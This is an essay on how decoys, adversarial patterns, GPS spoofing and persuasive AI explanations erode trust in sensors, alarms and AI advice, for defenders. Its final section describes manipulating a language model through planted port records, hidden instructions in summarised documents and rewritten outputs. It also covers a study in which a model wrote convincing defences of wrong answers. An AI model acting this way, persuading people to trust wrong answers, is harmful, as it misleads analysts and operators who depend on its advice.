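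A report can be hard to fake for reasons other than money. The air-defence officers at the Modern War Institute describe a Russian drone crew that follows signals intercepted by a satellite to what seems to be a Ukrainian Patriot battery, the American-made system that shoots down ballistic missiles. The crew sees a launcher, a generator and a radar on video, and attack drones destroy the radar. The next day, a Patriot shoots down a ballistic missile in the same area. A painted wooden decoy can look like a radar from high up but cannot intercept a missile, so the interception is strong evidence that a working battery remains, although it does not identify which vehicles belong to it.

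Movement can also be hard to fake. Attackers in the Red Sea have used fishing boats as camouflage for uncrewed explosive craft, and some boats carried dummies that could pass for a crew. A shore camera with an AI classifier may label such a craft as ordinary traffic. Radar confirms that a boat is there, so the two sensors appear to agree. But radar also measures the boat's movement, which the attacker can change only by moving differently. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, tested a check that compares the type of boat in the camera's label with how fast the radar track approaches the protected site.

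No recorded tracks of such attacks are public, so Reifschneider took real approaches by harmless vessels from a week of American AIS data and replaced the last part of each with a simulated attack. For boats posing as pleasure craft that began a direct run within four nautical miles, the check flagged 94–95% of runs at 15 to 20 knots. A check on speed alone flagged about 12%, and most of those were false alarms. An attacker can stay below the limits of both checks, but only by approaching slowly, which takes at least 31 minutes from six nautical miles and gives other defences a chance to detect the boat. This delay does not always protect the site, because a boat that turns towards it late may leave less than a minute of warning. The study also used AIS data in place of radar, and nobody has tested the checks at sea yet.

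The two checks together flagged 4.9% of harmless approaches overall and 12.3% of those by pleasure craft. Dividing 94% by 12.3% gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 8 for a fast, direct run, if both rates hold in the field. If, hypothetically, one pleasure boat in 1,000 is hostile, the chance that a flagged one is hostile is about 1 in 130. That is enough to justify pointing a camera at the boat or sending a patrol, but not firing on it. Reifschneider recommends using the checks to decide which boats need attention first.

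Evidence that is hard to fake may be missing even when the object is real. Ukrainian Patriot crews keep their radars silent much of the time to avoid detection, which the officers say makes decoys more believable. A Russian analyst who required radar emissions before accepting a battery as real would reject the decoys but also many real batteries. Silence is about equally likely from both, so its likelihood ratio is near 1, and the analyst may have only easily faked evidence to go on.

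### When nobody knows how many decoys there are

The example also assumed that the defender knew there were 40 decoys. Real defenders have to guess the number, and the adversary can change it overnight. For instance, the media figure that decoys made up half of Russia's drone swarms may be a fair average but badly wrong on a given night. Defenders can account for this by repeating the calculation over a range of possible numbers.

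| Decoys on the 80 sites without launchers | Single alerts that are real | Double alerts that are real, if 20% of decoys fool the second sensor | Double alerts that are real, if 80% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 61% | 90% | 69% |
| 20 | 49% | 82% | 53% |
| 40 | 35% | 69% | 36% |
| 60 | 27% | 60% | 27% |
| 80 | 22% | 53% | 22% |

The first ten decoys reduce the value of an alert more than the last forty do. With a decoy on every empty site, a single alert raises the chance of a launcher only from 20% to 22%, so it is almost worthless. Adding a second sensor that decoys seldom fool keeps that chance above half in every row, so it helps even when the number of decoys is unknown.

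A team can also work backwards from the decision. If it needs at least an even chance that a single alert is real before acting on it, the alerts stop being good enough at about 19 decoys. The team then only has to judge whether the adversary is likely to have that many, which is easier than estimating the number of decoys.

The number of alerts is an ambiguous clue. A rise from 22 alerts to 52 could mean 40 decoys or about 35 more launchers. Only closer inspection can tell the two apart, and the team should pick the alerts to inspect at random, because inspecting only suspicious ones will exaggerate the share of decoys. A small sample still leaves a lot of doubt. If three of ten inspected alerts are real, the usual 95% interval for the share of all alerts that are real runs from 11% to 60%, which is consistent with anything from about ten decoys to one on every empty site.

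Analysts can also check reported kills against the number of targets that exist. In May 2025 Russian officials claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems, and later that year as many as five more, although Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October. The Modern War Institute's officers take this as a sign that the decoys worked. Officials also have propaganda reasons to exaggerate, so the gap doesn't show how many decoys there were. But an analyst whose private tally of destroyed launchers exceeded the number in existence would know that it included decoys or double counting.

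### Attacks designed to fool the model

Decoys raise the denominator of the likelihood ratio. An adversary can also lower the numerator by hiding launchers so that the detector misses them. Much research studies one way to do this, computing a pattern that makes an AI model misread an image that a person would read correctly. RAND's 2022 report argued that using such attacks to hide objects from military AI matters less than this research implies.

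Zhang and colleagues imagined an adversary hiding a valuable vehicle from a system that combined cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. They acknowledged that computed patterns can work well in digital tests. In one, an attack cut a simple image classifier's accuracy from 73% to 18%, even though the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data. But when they printed patterns designed with full knowledge of the models and filmed a vehicle from a drone, the effect depended heavily on altitude and disappeared once the camera was too high to make out the pattern. In an audio test, a computed attack reduced a speaker-recognition system's accuracy from 82% to 70%, while adding static reduced it to 56%. An adversary has little reason to use a difficult attack when an easier one works better.

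They also argued that combining sensors helps, because a printed pattern that fools a camera will not fool a radar, but they were wary of simple majority voting. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, two of its three types of sensor had failed to recognise a person walking a bicycle. They preferred systems that keep a running record of each object as its label changes.

They calculated that even if a pattern hid a vehicle in 99% of video frames, a detector working at 30 frames a second would still recognise it about every 3.3 seconds. As they acknowledge in a note, this assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. But the pattern and the viewing angle hardly change from one frame to the next, so a detector that misses the vehicle in one frame will probably miss it in the one after.

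Later tests of printed patterns had mixed results. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that patterns weakened a vehicle detector in outdoor trials, but they used an older detector and assumed that the attacker knew it completely. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, detected no effect from printed decals. However, their physical test could rule out only success rates above 13.3%, and their simulations had predicted 12.1%, so the attack may work about as well as predicted. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) agrees with RAND that academic attacks may fail in the field, but it cites the RAND report for this, so it adds little independent evidence.

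RAND's argument covers only hiding. Zhang and colleagues left decoys to future work, and their case for combining sensors does not easily extend to them. No single rule for combining the sensors works well for both finding hidden launchers and weeding out decoys. To find hidden launchers, a defender should count an alert from either sensor. In the launcher example with 40 decoys and the better second sensor, this rule catches 19.6 of the 20 launchers on average, but only 35% of its alerts are real. To weed out decoys, the defender has to require both sensors to agree, which raises the share of real alerts to 69% but catches only 14.4 launchers on average.

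Reifschneider found the same division at sea. Computed patterns on a hull hid the boat from the camera in up to 29% of attempts, but none of 420 attempts made the classifier label a hostile boat as a harmless type. The number of images was small. When a pattern hides the boat, a radar track with no matching camera detection reveals it. A physical disguise leaves no such mismatch and requires no knowledge of the model.

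Russian forces already use cheap tricks of this kind. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* describes how they began painting vivid stripes on trucks in 2026, apparently to confuse the AI in Ukrainian drones. Experts told the broadcaster that the stripes could work until the Ukrainians retrained their models, and that a person would see through the trick easily. By November the Russians were also placing uniformed mannequins beside mock machine guns, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026). UNN adds that there is no reliable data on whether this works.

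The evidence that AI can recognize decoys is no firmer. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says AI recognition software can counter decoys that fool the human eye, as long as it receives fresh battlefield data. No controlled test of physical decoys against an AI detector appears to be public. Ordinary accuracy figures can't replace such a test, because Jacobs, Renshaw and colleagues treat telling a target from a decoy as a task beyond detecting or identifying it, and its difficulty depends on both the sensor and the quality of the decoy.

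The figure a team most needs is therefore the share of decoys that fool its detector, which was 80% in the launcher example. The team cannot look this figure up, but can estimate it by building or borrowing decoys like its adversary's and viewing them from the distances and angles at which its sensors normally work. It will have to repeat the test when the decoys change.

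## Keeping alarms believable when false signals set them off

A pilot who hears "Terrain, terrain, pull up" close to the ground has only seconds to react, while an analyst who doubts an alert can usually look at the site again. The warning comes from the ground proximity warning system, which helps crews avoid flying a working aircraft into ground they cannot see. Pilots train to climb at once and look for the cause afterwards. A false signal can set off the same warning when the aircraft is safe.

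Crews who obey a false alarm let the adversary steer them off a good approach, burn fuel and may climb steeply into the path of other traffic. Ignoring the alarm keeps them on their route, but if this becomes a habit, known as disuse, they lose protection when a warning is genuine. The loss of trust that follows repeated false alarms is called the crying-wolf effect.

### Thirty pilots and three false warnings

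In *A View from the Cockpit* (2020), Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues tested how pilots respond to such alarms. They recruited 30 pilots who were qualified on the Airbus A320 or had been in the past few years. Each pilot flew alone in a simulator, on a route of about 30 minutes, while an experimenter pressed buttons on request. After a practice flight, they each flew three more, with a different false warning in each flight and an interview after it. The warnings always came in the same order.

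| False warning | First response | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-proximity alarm just before landing | 20 pilots broke off the landing and 10 landed with the alarm sounding | Of the 20, 11 switched the system off before the second approach, 8 landed despite the alarm, and 1 broke off again and then switched it off |
| Phantom aircraft on a collision course, up to ten times in a flight | All but one pilot obeyed the system's instructions for as long as it gave them | 26 lowered the alert level or switched the system off, after 4.5 false instructions on average |
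| False landing guide leading to the wrong part of the runway | 26 broke off the approach, at about 930 feet on average, and 4 corrected by eye and landed | 23 of the 26 landed on the second approach and 3 on the third, all without the false guide |

Most pilots, 20 in all, obeyed the ground-proximity alarm on their first approach, but 19 of them no longer did by the second. They had good reasons, since the weather was fair, the terrain was mostly flat and some of them knew the airport. Of the ten who landed at the first attempt, seven had judged the alarm false, and five said the good weather let them act on that judgement.

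Pilots obeyed the false collision warnings for longer. An airliner's collision-avoidance system exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and, if one comes too close, tells the pilot to climb or descend. Pilots must comply within seconds. Some participants said that they get at most one such instruction a year, and air traffic control could see no intruder, so most participants realized that the traffic was false. Pilots still had to follow the instructions until they changed the system's setting. Fifteen left it in a mode that points out traffic without giving instructions, and 11 turned it off. Of the four who left it fully on, three also thought the warnings were false but judged it riskier to lower the alert level. Two pilots returned to their departure airport. One participant said that the system was "crying wolf". The pilots' responses probably varied so much because no checklist covers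 false collision warnings.

The glideslope is a radio beam that marks the correct descent path to the runway. The false one set off no alarm and looked normal until the pilots came out of cloud at 930 feet, just over a minute before touchdown, and saw the lights beside the runway that show whether an aircraft is too high or too low. Pilots who diagnosed the fault more precisely gave up less equipment. Eight concluded that only the vertical guidance was wrong and kept using the horizontal part of the same system, while eleven could not identify the problem and abandoned the whole system. Nine of those eleven switched to an approach based on GPS, which worked in the simulator but would be a poor choice wherever someone is also spoofing GPS.

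The experiment has limits that affect how far its numbers apply. Each pilot met each false warning in a single flight, in fair weather and without the second pilot who would normally share the decision. Eight pilots said the set-up limited them heavily, and 18 said it limited them somewhat. They knew the study was about cyber attacks on aircraft, so they were probably quicker to suspect a false warning than a crew on an ordinary flight would be. The order of the flights never changed, so they may also have been more suspicious by the third. Smith and colleagues measured trust only during the scenarios, so they could not tell whether the distrust would last. The study included no genuine alarms, so it shows pilots switching off their protection but not how often a crew would miss a real alarm just after hearing several false ones.

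### What crews have met in the air

Militaries now cause false alarms in airliners every day, mostly by accident. They spoof GPS to mislead drones and missiles, and passing airliners receive the same signals. OPSGROUP, a network for people in international flight operations, gathered 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials for six weeks in the summer of 2024 to study the problem. Its *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) found no case of anyone deliberately targeting a civilian aircraft, but the crews' experience indicates what a deliberate attack could achieve.

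The workgroup estimated that the number of flights affected by spoofing had risen from 300 a day in the first half of 2024 to 1,500 by late summer. Its greatest safety concern was the ground proximity warning. It called the number of false alerts "astounding" and said crews were getting used to distrusting warnings and were slower to react. It also described a "normalization of risk", in which airlines and crews gradually accept as routine a condition they would once have refused to fly in. Some crews said they had missed valid warnings among the many false ones that spoofing set off.

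The workgroup's evidence is stronger for the number of disrupted flights than for the change in behaviour. Controllers at one air traffic control centre filed 2,021 reports of GPS interference between January and July 2024, and the centre classed 595 of them as spoofing. They included 36 reports of terrain alarms and eight of aircraft climbing without clearance, while 382 aircraft needed a controller to steer them by radar. Thirty-six is a serious number for a warning that should almost never sound, but it is far fewer than one per spoofed flight. The true figure is certainly higher, because crews had begun to tell the workgroup that "we stop reporting, and become used to it". A team that tracks false alarms through voluntary reports should be wary of a falling count, because people may have stopped reporting.

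Nearly 2,000 people, almost all of them pilots, answered the workgroup's survey. About 70% rated their concern about flight safety as very high or extreme, and 74% had experienced spoofing. OPSGROUP warns against applying the 74% to all crews, because people who had a bad experience were more likely to reply. The survey recorded concern and loss of trust but did not test how people respond to an alarm.

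Other aviation-safety officials were less worried, telling The Wall Street Journal (2024) that spoofing had disrupted flights without posing major safety risks. In *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, a CNN report by Hunt (2026), Finnair's chief flight instructor calls it a daily nuisance that pilots can manage. The accident record can't yet show who is right. The workgroup fears that a crew will ignore a genuine terrain warning, but genuine warnings are so rare that a few years without such a crash would be likely even if many crews had become slower to respond.

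Interference was still a problem in 2026. Benoit Figuet, whose company tracks it, told CNN that it affected around 900 flights a day. That figure may not be comparable with the workgroup's, so it doesn't prove a decline. Finland's transport agency received 1,704 reports of interference in 2025 and 421 in the first two months of 2026, a higher monthly rate. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a guide for pilots in December 2025 and updated it in March 2026. RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026) highlights mistrust of flight-deck systems and "delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts" among the possible effects on pilots that the FAA guide lists. The FAA also warns that crews may find it hard to regain trust once they have lost it.

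GPS interference has contributed to one major disaster, although it did not directly cause the crash. On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines flight to Grozny in Russia lost GPS, and its crew reported "pull up" warnings near the airport, where fog made it difficult to land by radio beacon. After two failed landing attempts, the crew turned back. The aircraft later lost its main flight controls and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board. President Putin said in October 2025 that Russian air-defence missiles had exploded near it. Figuet and Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation in London, told CNN that without the interference the aircraft would probably have landed at Grozny. The radio beacon was an inadequate backup in fog, which probably mattered more than whether the crew believed the alarm.

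### Obeying an alarm that is probably false

False alarms should make pilots less confident that an alarm is genuine, for the same reason that decoys lowered the value of a detector's alerts. If a fleet's pilots used to hear one false terrain alarm for every genuine one, and spoofing adds 18 more false ones for each genuine one, the chance that an alarm is genuine falls from 50% to 5%. Pilots may still be right to obey, because that decision also depends on how much harm would come from ignoring a genuine alarm compared with obeying a false one.

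Let *C* be the cost of obeying a false alarm, *L* the loss from ignoring a genuine one, and *p* the chance that the alarm is genuine. Ignoring costs *pL* on average and obeying costs (1 − *p*)*C*, so obeying is the better choice whenever

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Smith and colleagues estimated that a Boeing 737 burns about $216 of extra fuel, at early-2019 prices, if it breaks off a landing and tries again. Suppose the whole delay costs $1,000 and a crash costs $500 million. Obeying the alarm is then worthwhile if at least one alarm in 500,000 is genuine. Near the ground, a crew that cannot see the terrain should therefore climb even when it strongly suspects a false alarm.

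At cruising height, obeying a terrain alarm is more dangerous than ignoring it. No land on Earth rises above about 29,000 feet, so a terrain alarm at 35,000 feet has to be false. A sudden climb in thin air slows the aircraft, and some crews told OPSGROUP that their speed had fallen quickly into the red band on the display, which marks a possible stall. The climb may also hurt people who have left their seats. The crew needs to read its height from the barometric altimeter, which measures air pressure, because a spoofer can falsify the GPS height.

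Abandoning one landing because of a false alarm does little harm, but a crew that gets the same one on every approach will eventually run short of fuel. OPSGROUP recommended a standard procedure for this case, because flying the same approach again is likely to set off the same alarm. In the simulator, the pilots had no such procedure, and most of them switched the system off or landed despite the alarm.

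### Rules for disregarding an alarm

The workgroup also proposed replacing the immediate reflex with a short evaluation, "even 5 seconds", in which the crew considers whether it can see the ground and whether it is at cruising height. The pause is harmless at cruising height, but on approach it reduces the aircraft's clearance above the ground. At a normal descent rate of about 700 feet a minute, an aircraft drops about 60 feet in five seconds. If the ground is closing at 3,000 feet a minute, the aircraft loses 250 feet of clearance. Pilots in the simulator who broke off the landing did so at about 404 feet on average, so losing 250 feet would use up a large part of their margin.

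It would therefore be safer to tie the rule to conditions the crew can check before the alarm sounds. Existing practice partly does this. According to Smith and colleagues, crews below 1,000 feet above the airfield may disregard a terrain alarm if they are fully certain of their position. An airline could add a second condition for alarms at cruising height and require an immediate climb everywhere else, particularly in cloud or at night near high ground. The crew's certainty has to come from a source the adversary has not tampered with. The moving map is not enough, because it relies on the same GPS signal that may have set off the alarm.

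Clear rules also reduce disagreements between pilots. OPSGROUP reported in 2024 that crews were inventing their own procedures, because most guidance came in company memos that were sometimes wrong, and that pilots disagreed about what to do, sometimes close to the ground. It recommended moving the guidance into the official manuals. European regulators were still working on common procedures in March 2026, when EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, and Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, published a joint plan. The plan includes updated guidance for pilots and controllers, according to MD80.it's *EASA ed EUROCONTROL pubblicano un joint Action Plan per garantire operazioni sicure* (2026), and proposes standard phrases for radio calls, according to CNN. Standard phrases would take little effort to introduce and would address the surprise climbs that worried controllers, since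 a controller who hears at once that a pilot is responding to a terrain alarm can move other aircraft out of the way.

### Switching off one part of an alarm

Pilots in the simulator often turned off a whole safety system because one of its warnings had become unbearable. A better option is to silence only the part that the false signal can affect, which requires a team to know what triggers each warning.

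| Warning | What drives it | What GPS spoofing does to it | Other false signals that could set it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead terrain alert | The aircraft's GPS position and height, compared with a stored map of the terrain | Sets it off falsely, or leaves it out of action | None needed |
| Basic ground-proximity alert | A radio altimeter, which measures height from echoes off the ground | Nothing, according to OPSGROUP | False echoes, as in the simulator study |
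| Collision-avoidance instruction | Replies from nearby aircraft | Nothing at close range, according to OPSGROUP | False replies, as in the simulator study |

OPSGROUP's advice follows from the first two rows. Where company procedures allow, crews can inhibit the look-ahead alerts at cruising height before they enter a spoofed area, and they should obey every basic alert immediately. This removes the false alarms that spoofing causes and keeps the basic alerts, which still work. Both kinds of alert can end in "pull up", so pilots need to learn the difference beforehand.

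Inhibiting the look-ahead alerts gives crews less warning of a mountain. Those alerts use a stored map of the terrain ahead, while the remaining alert uses a radio altimeter, which measures the ground beneath the aircraft. Someone also has to switch the look-ahead alerts back on, and OPSGROUP suggests setting reminders by position, not time, because spoofing can change the aircraft's clock. The alerts may still not return, because the system often malfunctions after spoofing even when the GPS signal is good again. The workgroup's first recommendation to industry was to repair this fault or give crews a way to reset the system in flight.

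The advice to obey every basic alert also rests on the assumption that the adversary spoofs only GPS. Smith and colleagues simulated false signals that reached the radio altimeter and set off a basic alert. Under that kind of attack, the rule would make crews abandon good landings. It is still the right rule near the ground, because a second approach is a small burden, but an airline that sees repeated basic alerts at one airport in clear weather should suspect something other than GPS spoofing and warn the controllers.

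### Briefing crews before they meet the signal

Crews can prepare because most interference happens in known places, and the workgroup considered knowing where spoofing happens the best mitigation. It advises crews to check a recent map of spoofed areas before departure, agree on what each pilot will do if a terrain alarm sounds, set a wristwatch to a reliable source, and start preparing the aircraft about 45 minutes or 300 nautical miles before the area.

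A little experimental evidence supports briefing. Smith and colleagues cite a 2018 simulator study by Patrick Gontar and others, in which pilots monitored their instruments less well during an attack on ground-based navigation aids, and a warning reduced the effect. Smith's own experiment did not compare briefed with unbriefed pilots. A briefing could do harm if it teaches crews to expect false alarms in general, because they may then doubt a genuine one. Briefers should name the alarm, the area and the conditions under which the crew may disregard it, and tell the crew to respond to all other alarms as usual.

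The briefing depends on someone knowing where the interference is. Official notices often apply "expect spoofing" to a whole control region, which the workgroup considered too vague to use. *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* (Ryan, 2026) reports a September 2026 finding by the US Government Accountability Office that the FAA lacks continuous monitoring for interference that threatens aviation communications. Planned interference is easier to announce. The US Department of the Interior (2026) tells its crews where to find notices of military GPS tests before a flight, including those from the FAA and the Coast Guard.

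Its bulletin came out two months after a King Air C90 crashed on approach to Ruidoso, New Mexico, on 14 May 2026, while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. According to the training company FlightSafety, investigators had not established whether the jamming contributed. Jamming blocks the signal rather than replacing it with a false one, so the accident is not evidence about false alarms, but it is a reason to check the notices even on a domestic flight.

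### Checks that do not use GPS

A crew that suspects its GPS is wrong can check it against the inertial system, ground beacons that give distance and bearing, or the position a controller reads from radar. Crews can also look for a shifted clock or an abnormal gap between ground speed and airspeed, which Boeing (2026) lists among the effects that crews have seen. An implausible wind reading is another sign, because the aircraft calculates wind from those two speeds. AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* reports that the revised guide also tells pilots to compare their position with sources other than satellites, and warns that the effects can persist after they leave the area.

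Some of these backups are less independent than they look. On some aircraft, the inertial system takes its starting position from GPS, so crews at an airport inside a spoofed area may have to switch GPS off and enter the position by hand. Other aircraft blend GPS into the inertial position during flight. The flight computer can also lose the ability to tune ground beacons, because it uses the GPS position to choose them. The terrain warning system receives GPS separately, so removing GPS from the flight computer does not protect it, though many pilots believed it did. Defenders in any field can look for this problem by checking where each backup gets its starting values and its clock.

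The workgroup also recommends a handheld GPS receiver, but this is only a partial check. Spoofing is likely if its readings differ from those of the aircraft's receiver, but matching readings don't rule it out, because the same false signal may have reached both. The workgroup advises placing the handheld receiver where it can receive the satellites but the aircraft's structure shields it from the horizon, where most spoofed signals come from.

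Non-GPS checks take money and attention. Controllers have less time for other traffic when they steer aircraft by radar, which the centre that filed the 2,021 reports had to do 382 times. Airports and governments have been removing ground beacons because GPS seemed to make them unnecessary, and the workgroup wants them to stop. Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month in 2024 while the airport improved its ground-based landing aids. Aircraft also need to be able to use the remaining beacons. In one paper, ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, asks states to check that the equipment an aircraft must carry to depart matches their minimum network of ground aids.

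### Signals that a receiver can authenticate

The checks described so far help a crew notice a false position. Authentication would let the receiver reject it before any alarm sounds. Galileo, the European Union's satellite-navigation system, has offered civilian users a free authentication service, called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication, since July 2025.

Galileo's satellites send a navigation message, which gives their orbits and clock settings, with a short code computed from the message and a secret key. They publish the key a little later. The receiver then checks that the key belongs to a series that Galileo has signed, recomputes the code and compares it with the one it received earlier. An impostor cannot compute the code for a fake message in time, because the key is still secret when the code has to arrive.

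The method works only if the receiver has roughly the right time from another source, since an impostor could use old keys against a receiver whose clock is wrong. Spoofing has already changed the clocks of airliners, so a receiver that takes its time only from satellites would be vulnerable. The code also protects the message's content but not its arrival time, which the receiver uses to measure distance, so an adversary who rebroadcasts genuine signals with a delay may still shift the position. An aircraft that rejects a false signal may be left with no satellite position, so it still needs the ground beacons.

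For most airliners, the main limit is the equipment. OPSGROUP reported in 2024 that most avionics still used a single GPS band, and the civil signals in that band carry no authentication. It asked regulators to require all new aviation receivers to support authentication as it becomes available. This would protect new aircraft first, so airlines cannot count on it for protection now. Military aircraft avoid the problem partly by using encrypted GPS signals that civilians cannot receive. Adding more satellite systems or frequencies without authentication would help only for a while, because a spoofer can imitate those too.

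### Receivers that flag inconsistency

A receiver can also compare its signals with each other and with what is physically possible. Genuine satellites are spread across the sky, while a false signal usually comes from one direction near the horizon. An antenna that measures direction can reject the false signal, and the workgroup favoured this over all other hardware. It estimated that each antenna would cost $10,000 to $100,000 before installation. American export controls and the need to certify new parts for flight were also obstacles, although the FAA's slide presentation *GPS/GNSS Jamming/Spoofing* mentions research on such antennas for civil aircraft. Software that estimates direction without a new antenna, or that detects a sudden jump in the clock, may be cheaper, but suppliers would have to adapt it to certified equipment.

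European industry was already updating its equipment by July 2026, according to MD80.it's *EASA ed EUROCONTROL organizzano un workshop sul GNSS interference Action Plan europeo* (2026). Until such receivers are common, an alert from outside the cockpit is the cheaper option. The workgroup suggested automatically messaging the crew when the data the ground receives from the aircraft contains impossible values, such as a clock that has jumped. It also suggested adding spoofed areas to the flight plan, as airlines already do with turbulence.

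The crying-wolf effect also applies to spoofing alerts, so crews will ignore one that often sounds when GPS is good. An adversary could also set off the alert deliberately, with a false signal too crude for any receiver to accept, to make crews abandon a correct GPS position. Designers can limit the damage with an alert that shows what disagrees, such as "GPS position differs from inertial by 12 miles", instead of only warning that GPS is unreliable. The crew can then check that difference against a beacon or with a controller, and keep using any sources that still agree.

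## Checking AI advice and explanations written to persuade

A crew can check an alert like "GPS position differs from inertial by 12 miles" by measuring the difference. AI advice more often comes with reasons in prose, which are harder to test. Suppose an analyst asks a language model whether the vessel in a blurred satellite image is a survey ship or a minelayer. The model answers "survey ship" and explains that the hull resembles a known class and that the ship made four survey voyages last year. The analyst can't tell from the image, so they judge the model's reasons instead. The reasons sound right, so the analyst reports a survey ship.

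A language model can write equally fluent reasons for "minelayer". If convincing explanations accompany wrong answers about as often as right ones, their likelihood ratio is near 1. An explanation becomes evidence only when the analyst checks something in it, such as whether the ship made those four voyages.

An adversary can supply misleading reasons by planting false port records for the model to cite, hiding instructions in a document the model will summarise, or rewriting the explanation before it reaches the screen. A model can also write a fluent defence of a wrong answer without an adversary, so the operator's checks have to work in all of these cases.

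### Measuring trust in wrong answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested how well such explanations hold people's trust. They call the deliberate use of framing to keep people trusting a wrong answer an adversarial explanation attack, and they measure its success with the *trust miscalibration gap*:

Δ*T*(*q*, *s*) = E[*T*(*u*, *q*, *a*)] − E[*T*(*u*, *q*, *b*)]

Here *q* is a question and *s* is a framing strategy, meaning a choice of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. *T* is the trust that user *u* reports on a scale from 1 to 7, and E is the average over users. The adversarial explanation *a* uses the strategy to defend a wrong answer, while the honest explanation *b* accompanies a right answer. The gap is the average trust in *a* minus the average trust in *b*, so it is well below zero if people can tell wrong answers from right ones. Even a gap of zero is bad,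 because people then trust wrong answers as much as right ones, and a positive gap means that they trust wrong answers more.

The 205 participants came from a US university and from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each saw 40 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style test for language models, along with an AI's answer to each question and a short explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. The language model Llama 3.3 wrote the explanations and was told to argue for whichever answer it received. Participants rated their trust and then chose the main reason for their rating, such as the explanation or their own knowledge.

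| Ratings | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.38 | 4.75 | −0.37 |
| Participant relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Participant relied on their own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium questions | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
| Hard questions | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
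| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |

Participants relied on the explanation for about 65% of their ratings, and in those ratings they trusted wrong answers almost exactly as much as right ones. The small sample is unlikely to account for this, because the 95% interval for the difference is only −0.05 to 0.18. For about 21% of ratings they relied on their own knowledge, and there they trusted wrong answers much less than right ones. Participants chose what to rely on, and those who already knew the answer needed an explanation less, so the comparison doesn't prove that reading explanations made anyone worse at spotting errors. But operators are most likely to consult an AI when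 they don't know the answer, which is when the explanations protected participants least.

Explanations that cited publications or statistics earned more trust than plain ones in nearly every subject. Neutral wording earned more trust than flattery or sympathy in most subjects, so the most trusted explanations resembled ordinary expert writing. An analyst who has learned to distrust pushy or emotional text would have missed them. Layout made little difference except in mathematics and logic, where tables and highlighting raised trust.

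### How far the ratings can be trusted

The average trust miscalibration gap in Fan and colleagues' study is negative, although they write that "a positive trust miscalibration gap emerges". The gap is positive for hard questions and in two subject areas, and close to zero where people relied on the explanation. The results support the narrower claim that a good explanation removes most of the difference in trust between right and wrong answers when readers can't judge the answer on their own.

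The study's ranking of the most persuasive strategies is weaker evidence. It combined seven styles of reasoning with three kinds of evidence, three tones and two layouts, making 126 combinations. Each received an average of about 45 ratings for wrong answers and 15 for right ones. A rough calculation from the published variances gives a margin of error of about one point either way, while the largest gap in the ranking is 0.91. A neutral tone appears in six of the ten strongest combinations and six of the ten weakest. All ten of the weakest used equations or proofs, but the study used those only for mathematics and logic, where participants noticed wrong answers more often anyway. A defender can reasonably conclude that citations raise trust, but shouldn't build a filter around the top-ranked combinations.

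The paper also lists people who began with strong trust in AI among the most vulnerable. On average they rated wrong answers 4.61, a little higher than everyone else did. But they rated right answers 5.78, so they told the two apart better than most participants.

The experiment's conditions differed from those in a watch room. Participants rated how much they trusted the explanation but never chose an answer, so it is unclear how many would have followed an explanation rated 4.5. The task used exam questions with nothing at stake, and 84 of the 205 participants were aged 18 to 24. Fan and colleagues suggest that their estimates are a lower bound for more complex settings, where people work under time pressure. That may be right, but an operator may also have a second sensor to check or a colleague to ask, and the participants had neither.

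Wrong advice can mislead even experienced professionals. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. Those who were given suggestions containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower. Neither study varied how persuasive the explanations were, so they don't show how much persuasive framing adds to the effect.

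The gap can't show that either, because both the answer and the explanation change between the two cases it compares. An earlier experiment came closer to separating them. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) had 1,192 participants rate their belief in news headlines before and after seeing an AI's verdict. Some saw only a false verdict, and others saw a false verdict with an explanation that GPT-3, an early language model, wrote for it. Besides the finding in its title, the paper reports that such explanations can strengthen belief in misinformation. Both experiments used models much weaker than those available at the end of 2026. Newer models probably write more convincing defences of wrong answers, but nobody has repeated Fan's experiment with one.

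Fan and colleagues also assume a powerful adversary, who can retrain the model, intercept its text before it reaches the screen, or manipulate the model through prompts. The first two are system compromises, which security staff have remedies for. The results still apply to text produced by planted sources or ordinary errors, because the participants saw only the text, which would have read the same.

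### Explanations tuned to the reader

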